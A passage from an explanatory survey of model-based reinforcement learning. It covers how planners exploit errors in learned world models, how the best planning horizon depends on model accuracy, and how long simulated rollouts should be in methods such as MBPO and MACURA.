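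J(π) > J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

An agent that trusts this model would give up the better policy for the worse one. Even a 1% error can cause this by reversing the ranking of two policies with similar returns. Much larger errors may leave the ranking intact, as when a model halves every return. The definition is based on an earlier one of reward hacking, in which a flawed reward function causes the reversal instead of a flawed world model.

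The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable if the agent's options include some policy together with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. The two exceptions are a model that ranks all the policies correctly and the trivial case in which every policy has the same return, either in reality or in the model.

The proof can be pictured as two landscapes over the same policies, with the real return as the height of one and the predicted return as the height of the other. If their directions of steepest ascent differ at any policy, some small change to that policy goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the directions to agree throughout the set. In a finite environment, both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement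 in even one small region means the two returns rank all policies alike.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because small changes to a policy are still possible within that set. Restricting it to a finite list of policies might help. Earlier work showed that, under mild conditions, any finite list allows an imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. The 2026 paper shows that these conditions don't guarantee the same for world models, and leaves open which conditions would.

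This shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies might differ by a millionth of a point, and the agent might never compare them. A designer mostly cares about large reversals, and a shorter effective horizon can rule those out.

### The safe-horizon theorem

Choose a tolerance τ, and count a reversal as serious if one policy is really better by more than τ while the model rates the other better by more than τ. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, over all states and actions. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the reward function, then no serious reversal is possible as long as

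1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2

The right-hand side is the safe horizon. To derive it, note that in a serious reversal the model's errors about the two policies add up to more than 2τ, so it must be wrong about at least one of them by more than τ. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits the error for any single policy. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the limit is

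h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Setting this equal to τ and solving for h gives the formula.

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in a single step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step (δ = 0.01) allows an effective horizon of 11. If δ is 0.0001, the effective horizon is 101. Making the model 100 times more accurate lengthens the horizon only about tenfold.

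Part of the reason is that the tolerance stays at 1 while the possible total reward grows. An effective horizon of 101 allows a return of up to 101, so a tolerance of 1 is very strict. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, the same limit on the error gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

| Largest misplaced probability, δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the largest return |
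|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

A variant of the simulation lemma's two-state example shows that the theorem's guarantee can't be strengthened in general. In reality, action A keeps the agent in the state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action B has a 1% chance at each step of moving it to the state that gives no reward and has no exit. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A returns 11 and always choosing B returns 10, but the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B. At any longer effective horizon, the two returns differ by more than 1.

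Most models' errors do less harm than the worst case. The paper works through two exploitable pairs of three-state models with an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversals in the two pairs were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

The theorem's other limits matter more in practice. It covers only fully observed environments with finitely many states and actions. Like the simulation lemma, it treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong, so for a system like the lane, δ would be 1 and the safe horizon would be 2, however good the model is. δ is also a maximum, so testing on held-out data can't measure it. The theorem gives a reason to prefer shorter effective horizons when the model is poor, in line with a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues, but it seldom gives a number that a designer can use.

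### Watching a search go wrong

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation as it happened. An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a neural network give a confident wrong answer. The researchers made one by adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with 99% confidence. A planner does something similar when it adjusts actions until a world model predicts success.

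Tian and colleagues' main test used DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal. The planner used the cross-entropy method, starting from 300 random sequences of 25 actions. In each round, it fitted a new distribution to the 30 sequences whose predicted end states were closest to the goal, then drew the next 300 sequences from it. After 30 rounds, it returned the average of the final distribution as its plan. Researchers usually execute only this final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, always from the same starting point, on 148 problems.

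The share of successful plans rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the real cost, measured in the simulator, began rising after round 11. For 122 of the problems, at least one round produced a plan that worked, but the final plan failed on 64 of those, or 52%. In these cases the planner found a working plan and then replaced it with one that had a lower predicted cost.

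To see why, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and real costs. Early in the search, the candidates differ in quality and the model's predictions reflect this. At round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference the planner used to choose between candidates was error.

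On Wall, the error came from a mismatch in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, although its validation loss looked normal. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped.

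This makes Wall an unusually bad case, but Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran into a similar problem while testing LeWorldModel. When Singh mistakenly fed actions to the model at the wrong scale, every automatic check passed, but success was 46% instead of 84%, and 22 of the 27 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they had started.

### Why the model could not flag its own bad plans

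One defence is to check whether a plan leads the model to predict states unlike its training data. Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores, which measure this difference. They rated each score by how often it correctly told a failing plan from a working one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example achieved 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The predicted cost was hardly better than chance.

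These scores fail because they are based on the predicted future, which the planner has optimised. A failing plan's predicted end looks like an ordinary picture of the agent at its goal. Checking the actions helped a little on Wall, where some were larger than any in the data. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

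The researchers' own remedy, the round-trip check, compares the predicted future with the planned actions. A small extra network, trained on real recordings, looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers the action that would lead from one to the other. If the planned action differs, the planner penalizes the plan. On Wall, the check catches oversized actions because the predicted movement is too small for them.

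DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state, so the check infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, the network inferred this sum almost perfectly, but its guesses at the individual actions were no better than always guessing the average.

The table compares what the researchers tried on Wall, all without replanning.

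| Change to the planner or the model | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| None (300 candidates, 30 rounds) | 0.39 |
| 60 rounds | 0.28 |
| 900 candidates per round | 0.45 |
| Actions kept within the range of the data | 0.52 |
| Stopping at the best round | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement within an ensemble of models | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected positions | 0.82 |

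The check also raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79 and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It depends on being able to infer the planned actions from the predicted states. On Reacher, a jointed arm with more complicated dynamics, it raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41.

### Planners that showed little of this

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Four of the seven were on Wall. The others were on Reacher, at 47%, and on Cube, at 16% and 17%, so the bad position data can't fully explain the failures.

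In the other six combinations, the planner lost at most 8% of the problems it had solved. DINO-WM lost none on Push-T or in a maze, so searching for longer did no harm there, and the round-trip check brought no significant gain on either task. In the maze, success fell from 1.00 to 0.92 with the check, so it makes sense to test a planner before repairing it. Testing requires executing many plans, which is easy in a simulator but can be expensive or dangerous outside one.

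Replanning also hides much of the damage. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent observe its surroundings again after carrying out a plan. With a second plan, the ordinary planner succeeded on 88% of the problems, compared with 89% with the check. Replanning was not enough on Cube, where the planner succeeded on 70% of the problems without the check and 81% with it.

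*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that its main planner, which combines gradients with sampling, exploits the model's errors more than planners that sample at random, even though gradients point straight towards whatever raises the score. All the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. Much of this overestimate probably came from the terminal value function, which was deliberately fitted to the better outcomes in the data. A gap between predicted and real returns is therefore not always caused by the search.

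### A better predictor that planned worse

Singh compared three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom: the released model, an early reimplementation that handled the training data incorrectly, and a corrected one. The table gives each model's one-step error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the share of goals it reached in 50 episodes.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
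|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reimplementation | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reimplementation | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with model accuracy for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for far ones. Given 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished farther from the goal on average than an agent acting at random, because they overshot. Extra time helped the least accurate model a lot but the others very little.

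Singh suggests that a more accurate model may help the planner tell which actions reduce the cost, so that it chooses nearly the largest actions available. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the overshooting could instead come from a longer input. The two models that overshot take the last three images as input, while the early reimplementation takes only one. Comparing these three models can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the longer input.

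The planning horizon was also 25 actions throughout. For a goal 100 steps away, the planner usually couldn't find a plan that got there, so it chose the plan whose predicted end looked closest to the goal. The failures may therefore come from this measure of closeness and not from the model's predictions. The far goals were also unusual because only recordings that ran to their time limit were long enough to supply them, and the policy that made the recordings had failed in all but 1.5% of those.

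Each model came from a single training run, and a separate experiment by Singh gives a good reason not to generalise from one. The experiment was planned in advance and used 110 matched pairs of goals. The early reimplementation reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals behind the wall. With the actions at the correct scale, the difference fell to 13 points. The corrected model reached goals in the same room 6 points less often, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

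## How the best planning horizon depends on the model's accuracy

An agent with an exact model and unlimited computing time has no reason to plan only a short way ahead. Errors in the model are a reason to shorten the horizon, but doing so has its own drawback, which is easiest to measure when the model is exact.

### Planning with an exact model

Suppose the lane agent's model, x⁺ = 1.1x + u, is exact and nothing disturbs the vehicle. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², so the agent aims to stay near the centre without steering hard. It plans H steps ahead, adds up their penalties and ignores everything later. The starting offset is small enough that the steering limit doesn't matter.

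With H = 1, the agent never steers, because it counts only the current offset, which it can't change, and steering would add to the cost. The offset grows by a tenth at every step until the vehicle leaves the lane. With H = 2, the agent steers by −0.55x, which leaves 55% of the offset after each step, and the total cost is 5.3% above the lowest possible. With H = 3 the excess is 0.13%, and with H = 4 it is 0.003%.

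Other systems need longer horizons. Control engineers call a system stable under a controller if it settles at its target and small pushes don't drive it far away. One way to prove stability is to follow V(x), the lowest cost the planner can find over the next H steps from state x. Let ℓ be the cost of the step the agent actually takes. Under mild conditions, the system is stable if V falls at every step by at least a fixed share α of that cost:

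V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α·ℓ, with α above 0 and at most 1

The same inequality keeps the total cost within 1/α times the lowest possible.

Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, worked out how far ahead an agent must plan for this to hold. The answer depends on a number M that measures how hard the system is to control. From any state, the lowest total cost is at most M times the lowest cost of a single step. If the agent replans after every step, it is enough that

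H ≥ 2 + ln(M − 1)/(ln M − ln(M − 1))

For the lane, M is about 1.77 and the formula correctly gives a minimum horizon of 2 steps. For M = 10 the minimum is 23 steps, and for large M it grows like M·ln M. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) notes that designers can compute α and the minimum horizon from the bounds provided by any controller already known to stabilize the system.

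Beyond the minimum, the guarantee improves quickly and then levels off. For M = 10, the formula for α gives these limits.

| Planning horizon | Guaranteed limit on total cost |
|---|---|
| 22 | none |
| 23 | 59 times the lowest possible |
| 30 | 1.8 times |
| 40 | 1.18 times |
| 60 | 1.02 times |

Extending the planning horizon from 23 steps to 30 makes a nearly worthless guarantee useful, but extending it from 40 to 60 improves the guarantee only slightly and takes more computing time at every decision.

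Real systems often do better than the guarantee. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, give a linear example with two variables in which a planner with H = 3 quickly brings the system to its target, although V doesn't fall fast enough to satisfy the inequality from some starting states. With H = 4, the inequality holds from every starting state they tested. It also holds with H = 3 if V only has to fall over every two steps instead of every step.

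With an exact model, executing more of each plan before replanning can shorten the horizon the agent needs. Grüne and colleagues' minimum horizon for M = 10 drops from 23 steps to 14 if the agent executes half of each plan before replanning. Pannek and Worthmann warn that executing more steps at a time can make the controller less robust, and the lane agent that executed eight steps without a new observation shows why.

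### Shorter horizons leave fewer policies to choose from

When an agent learns its model from limited data, a shorter horizon can improve its choices as well as save time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this in terms of overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few points ends up fitting the noise. An agent that picks the best of many policies using a model built from a few observations can overfit in the same way. Lowering the discount factor shortens the horizon and reduces the number of policies the agent chooses among.

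The task's discount factor determines how good a policy really is, but the agent can plan with a smaller one, γ. Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (unless there are ties), because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward regardless of the transitions. As γ rises, the set of such policies grows and never loses a member. For γ close enough to 1, it contains almost every policy. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal.

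Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some environment. If a policy is optimal in one environment at a low γ, we can slow that environment down by adding a fixed chance, at every step, that nothing changes. A suitably higher γ exactly offsets the delay. Every policy's return is then multiplied by the same number, so the same policy is still optimal.

This leads to a bound on the agent's loss, meaning how much less it earns than the best policy would. Write h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) that the agent plans with and h₀ for the task's own effective horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, then with probability at least 1 − p

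loss ≤ (h₀ − h) + 2h²·√(ln(2·S·A·Π/p)/(2n))

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that can be optimal at this γ, and n is how many times the agent has observed the outcome of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from trusting a model built from n observations. It grows with h, because h² and Π both increase, and shrinks with more data.

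One example is a task with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The bound is calculated at 95% confidence, with Π set to its maximum of 1,024 for simplicity. With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is smallest at an effective horizon of about 10 steps. With a million, it is smallest at about 96, so 100 times more data allows a horizon about 10 times longer. The bound is very loose, because even its smallest value with 10,000 observations allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100. Like the safe-horizon theorem, it is more useful for deciding which way to adjust the horizon than for choosing its exact length.

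The experiments are more informative about the size of the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action leads to one of five possible next states. The agent learned a model from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour, each 10 steps long, and then computed the best policy for that model at several values of γ. The researchers scored the policies in the real environment using the task's discount factor of 0.99.

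The loss was U-shaped in γ. Very low values made the agent short-sighted, and very high values made it overfit. More data lowered the whole curve and moved its minimum to a higher γ. This held on average and in almost every individual environment. Scoring policies in the learned model instead always made a higher γ look better, so an agent can't detect overfitting by checking its horizon against its own model.

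Even with the most data, the best γ averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of under three steps in a task whose own effective horizon is 100. The best horizon is unlikely to be this short elsewhere. In these environments, each step can take the agent at random to any of half the states, so the effects of an action fade quickly and looking further ahead helps little.

The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but too little time to sample many futures from it, because a small sample is itself an inaccurate model of what could happen. In a simulated rock-collecting task, the agent planned with UCT, a search method that estimates the value of each action by sampling possible futures. With 5,000 sampled futures per decision, performance peaked at a moderate depth, and the best depth increased with 20,000 and again with 100,000.

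To choose γ without knowing the real environment, the agent can hold back part of its data. For each candidate γ, it computes a policy from one part and evaluates it in a model built from the other, then keeps the γ that does best on average. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. But a model built from very little held-back data looks less random than the real environment, which can make a short-sighted policy seem better than it is.

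### One step or as many as possible

Jiang and colleagues' agent has no estimate of what happens beyond its horizon. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) add one, a terminal value function, in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*. They study linear systems with quadratic costs, like the lane with its cost of x² + u², but with any number of variables. Their planner uses MPC with horizon H, and both its model and its terminal value function contain errors.

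Such a planner in effect works backwards from the terminal value function. Each planning step uses the model to turn an estimate of the cost from some point onward into an estimate from one step earlier. In the simplest form of their bound, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ below 1 and adds a new error m that comes from the model. If the terminal value function starts with an error of p, then after H − 1 steps the error is, up to a constant factor, at most

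m/(1 − ρ) + (p − m/(1 − ρ))·ρ^(H−1)

This is the rollout recursion from earlier with a stretching factor below 1, and the error again approaches a steady level, m/(1 − ρ). If the terminal value function's error starts above that level, each extra planning step improves the estimate, and the bound keeps falling as H grows. If it starts below, each extra step makes the estimate worse, and H = 1 is best. The full bound is more complicated when the controls need several steps to influence every variable, but its minimum is still at either the shortest or the longest horizon.

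"As many as possible" usually means only a few steps, because ρ^(H−1) soon becomes negligible. Shi and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the controllability index, which is the number of steps the controls need to push the state in every direction. In simulations with 10 variables and 2 controls, where this index was 5, performance settled once H exceeded it. Most of the 25 controllers they tested did best either at H = 1 or at the longest horizons. A few did best at intermediate horizons, such as H = 2 or 3, but by small margins.

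The lane example illustrates both the rule and an exception to it. Suppose the agent has learned x⁺ = 1.2x + u, but the real factor is still 1.1. The table shows how much the cost exceeds the lowest possible cost.

| Planning horizon | Exact model, no terminal value | Wrong model, no terminal value | Wrong model, exact terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves the lane | leaves the lane | 0.72% |
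| 2 | 5.28% | 2.23% | 1.27% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.54% | 1.38% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 1.23% | 1.40% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.40% | 1.40% |

In the last column, the agent has a perfect terminal value function, so planning further with a wrong model only adds error, and one step is best. Without a terminal value function, Shi and colleagues' bound always falls as the horizon grows, but the agent with the wrong model performs best at H = 3. A short horizon makes the agent steer too little, while the model's overestimate of how fast offsets grow makes it steer too much, and at H = 3 the two errors nearly cancel. A bound that adds up the sizes of errors can't capture this cancellation. Similar cancellations may explain the exceptions in the simulations.

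Shi and colleagues also considered an agent that keeps learning while it acts and has no terminal value function. They measured its regret, which is how much worse it performs in total than the ideal controller. With a fixed horizon, the agent loses a little performance at every step because it is short-sighted, so regret eventually grows in proportion to time, however good the model becomes. This loss falls exponentially with H, while the model error falls only as a power of time. The horizon therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of time for the loss to fall as fast as the model error, so it doubles when the number of elapsed time steps is squared. Regret then grows with the square root of time, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Simulations of a three-variable system, using a slightly modified algorithm, showed the same difference between a fixed horizon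 of 3 and a growing one.

Later work extends the analysis to more realistic controllers. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2024) gives a joint condition on the horizon and the model error that guarantees stability. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, cover nonlinear systems with limits on the controls. They bound the ratio of the agent's cost to the ideal cost. The horizon that minimizes this bound approximates the best one, but they recommend it only as a rough starting point for tuning. When the model is exact, their results still favour a longer horizon.

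### Why the two results do not conflict

Jiang and colleagues found that an intermediate horizon was best, while Shi and colleagues' bound is smallest at either the shortest or the longest horizon. The main reason is that old errors fade in Shi and colleagues' systems, because good control keeps pulling the state back towards its target. The total error therefore levels off, after which planning further adds no more error. Jiang and colleagues' bound includes no such fading. A wrong transition can send the agent to a completely different state, and the second term keeps growing with h² until it outweighs the benefit of planning further ahead.

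Small errors also matter less in a linear system. If the lane agent's model is slightly wrong, it steers slightly wrongly, and near the best steering, performance worsens only with the square of the steering error. In an environment with two actions, an error either leaves the choice unchanged or flips it. Shi and colleagues also assume that the model is accurate enough to stabilize the real system, whereas Jiang and colleagues' agents sometimes had only two or three observations of each action in each state.

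One-step planning can be best in Shi and colleagues' analysis only because the terminal value function covers everything after that step. Without that function, a short horizon reduces the agent's foresight, a loss represented by the first term of Jiang and colleagues' bound. In both settings, a better model justifies a longer horizon if nothing else changes. The horizon grows much more slowly with data in Shi and colleagues' analysis because what lies beyond the horizon shrinks exponentially as it lengthens, so a few extra steps capture nearly all of it.

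### Best horizons measured in current models

Neither theory covers a neural network that predicts a compressed representation of camera images or joint positions, so the best horizon has to be measured. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces a world model for simulated bodies and reports one of the more direct tests. Its agent searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method, adds a learned terminal value function, and replans after every action. The test used trained models that normally plan 6 steps ahead and changed only the planning horizon.

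| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running (cheetah) | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at 6 steps, and planning took more than three times as long. Increasing the horizon from 6 to 12 steps raised returns on the cart by only 8%.

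Prediction error doesn't explain why the finger task suffered so much more than the others. Between 5 and 20 steps, the rollout error grew about eightfold on that task and five- to sixfold on the other three. One of those three was the cart task, where planning 20 steps ahead still beat planning 6. The test also can't separate the effect of the model's errors from that of a harder search, because the planner sampled the same number of candidates at every horizon, although a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to get right as a 6-step plan. Training used sequences of only 8 steps, so a different training method might change the best horizon.

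In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found a case where a short horizon was the bigger problem. They trained world models on simulated robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The planner rated each candidate action sequence by how close its predicted states came to an image of the target. To measure how far ahead this method works, they checked whether the model ranked an expert's next actions above at least 90% of random alternatives. With five-step rollouts, it did so only for targets 5 to 10 steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger lowered its prediction error but didn't extend this range.

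They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. With a five-step rollout, success was 92% when the target was 5 steps away but 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at the longer distance, so perfect prediction would have raised success by only about one percentage point. As in the earlier cup-moving task, an arm sometimes has to move away from its target first, and a five-step rollout is too short to show the benefit of such a detour.

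Longer rollouts helped despite their larger errors. When the rollout was long enough to reach the target, the model reliably ranked the expert's actions at least 20 steps ahead. When the agent replanned after every step, extending the planning horizon from 5 to 30 steps raised its success rate on whole tasks from 30% to 52%. The longer horizon required six times as much computation, but a 30-step planner limited to the same computation as the 5-step planner still reached 47%.

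The two studies loosely fit the rule from linear systems. An agent that stops after five steps and measures the distance to its goal is using that distance as a poor terminal value function, so planning further is worth the extra model error. HaM-World's planner has a learned value function at the end of its rollouts, so it has less to gain from a long horizon. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) similarly attributes the failures of Singh's corrected model on far goals to the planner's objective rather than the model's predictions.

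If the measure of progress works only at short range, the planner can aim for a closer target instead of using a longer horizon. Alrasheed and colleagues kept the five-step rollout but replaced the final goal with a subgoal five steps ahead, and the success rate rose from 30% to 76%. They took the subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode and left open how an agent could find them without one.

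## Training a policy on simulated experience: how long the rollouts should be

A planner that chooses each action on the spot uses a rollout once and discards it. In background planning, the rollout becomes training data for a policy, so the model's errors can end up in the policy, where replanning can't remove them. Rollout length matters here much as the planning horizon does. Long rollouts take the policy into situations that the recorded data doesn't contain, while short ones are more accurate.

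### Short branches from real states

Many early methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task. A 1,000-step task then required a 1,000-step rollout, so researchers often tested on shortened tasks. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) separated rollout length from task length with an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It starts rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment, at any stage of the task, and runs each for only k steps. Sutton's original Dyna did the same with k = 1.

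The agent first acts in the environment and stores every step. It then trains an ensemble, a group of several neural networks, each on a different random resample of this data. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward. The agent then draws a large batch of stored states and simulates k steps from each, following its current policy and picking one of the networks at random for every prediction. It saves these simulated steps in a second store.

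Soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, trains the policy on the simulated steps and learns a value function that estimates the rewards after the k steps. Because simulated data is plentiful, MBPO can make 20 to 40 updates for every real step, more than is usually stable for model-free algorithms.

### A bound that favours not using the model

Janner and colleagues derived a lower limit on the policy's real return. Let ε_π be the largest share of probability by which the new policy's choice of action differs from that of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the average share of probability that the model misplaces in one step on that data, taken at the worst time step. With rewards between 0 and 1, and h again standing for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the bound simplifies to

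real return ≥ return in the branched rollouts − 2h·[ε_π·γ^k·h + 2ε_π + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)]

The first term in the brackets arises because the rollouts start from states the old policy reached, which the new one might never visit. Following the new policy for longer reduces this mismatch, so the term shrinks as k grows. The last term is the model's error, which adds up over the k steps.

Going from k steps to k + 1 lowers the first term by ε_π·γ^k, which is at most ε_π, and raises the last by at least 2ε_π. Every extra step therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the model is perfect on its training data. Taken literally, the bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

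The 2ε_π in the last term is a worst-case allowance for how much less accurate the model becomes when the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the actual effect by training models on one policy's data, improving the policy further without retraining the models, and recording the models' error on each new version of the policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that supplied the data, but more slowly for models with more training data.

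If ε′ is the model's error under the new policy, it can replace ε_m + 2ε_π in the last term. One more step then improves the bound as long as

ε′ < ε_π·γ^k

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps if ε′ is 0.09, and 69 steps if ε′ is 0.05. If ε′ is 0.1 or more, the best length is still zero. This length is so sensitive to ε′ that the formula is a poor way to choose k. Janner and colleagues used the formula only to justify short rollouts, and chose the actual lengths by experiment.

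Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this theory covers stochastic environments, while the experiments used a deterministic simulator. In such a simulator, as in the lane, even a slightly wrong prediction counts as completely wrong. They also find it contradictory that the bound favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, since errors accumulate with length. In their own analysis, the error always grows with the length of the branch, so short branches are always better. Their objection about randomness is more convincing, because a nearly perfect model adds almost no error per step and a longer rollout helps correct for outdated starting states.

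### One step is hard to beat

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using the full 1,000-step tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience. SAC learned only slightly faster when it made about as many updates as MBPO without the model, so most of the gain came from the simulated data.

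The researchers compared rollout lengths on Hopper. A schedule that increased the length from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but a fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit. At 200 steps the model was still accurate enough to use, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Even a single simulated step adds to the stored data, because the model predicts what would happen if the current policy acted in a state where the data only records what happened when an older policy did. Short rollouts also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model and in reality were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

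These gains don't carry over to every benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested methods of this kind on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine. Adding simulated rollouts made performance significantly worse in most of its environments. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley, 2025) traced MBPO's failures there to two details of the model. Its targets for rewards and state changes have very different scales, which keeps it from learning the rewards properly. It also predicts the change in state rather than the next state, which makes its predictions more variable. Barkley's remedy, FTFL, beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, so rollouts can do harm for reasons unrelated to their length.

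### Stopping where the model is unreliable

A schedule gives all rollouts the same length at a given point in training, even though the model's accuracy varies between states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead gives each state its own horizon, based on the largest cumulative model error around that state. The agent uses the model up to that horizon and relies on model-free updates beyond it.

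Xiao and colleagues split the cumulative error up over time and estimated it with temporal-difference learning. This method normally estimates a state's future reward by adding the reward of one step to the estimate for the next state, but they applied it to errors instead of rewards. Their agent learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods they compared it with.

Later methods mostly use the ensemble. Its networks learn nearly the same function where training data is plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ where data is scarce, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each network represents the environment's own randomness separately, by the spread of its predicted distribution.

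*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, an algorithm based on this idea. After each simulated step, MACURA compares the predictions of seven networks in pairs and averages how far apart they are. If the average reaches a threshold, it discards that step and ends the rollout.

The threshold depends on how much the networks disagree about familiar states. MACURA runs a few hundred rollouts at once, all starting from states in the training data, and measures the disagreement after the first step of each. It takes the level that 95% of the rollouts stay below, multiplies it by a factor that the designer sets for each task, and averages the result over all rounds so far. MACURA also has a fixed limit of 10 steps, because the rule checks each step separately and can't detect small errors that add up.

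On Walker, a two-legged robot, MACURA's rollouts were short early in training and grew longer as the model improved. The average length can fall below one step, because the algorithm may discard a rollout's first step. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, but part of its advantage came from a better way of exploring. When MBPO explored in the same way and used a carefully tuned schedule, it learned about as fast as MACURA in some environments.

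### Keeping track of accumulated errors

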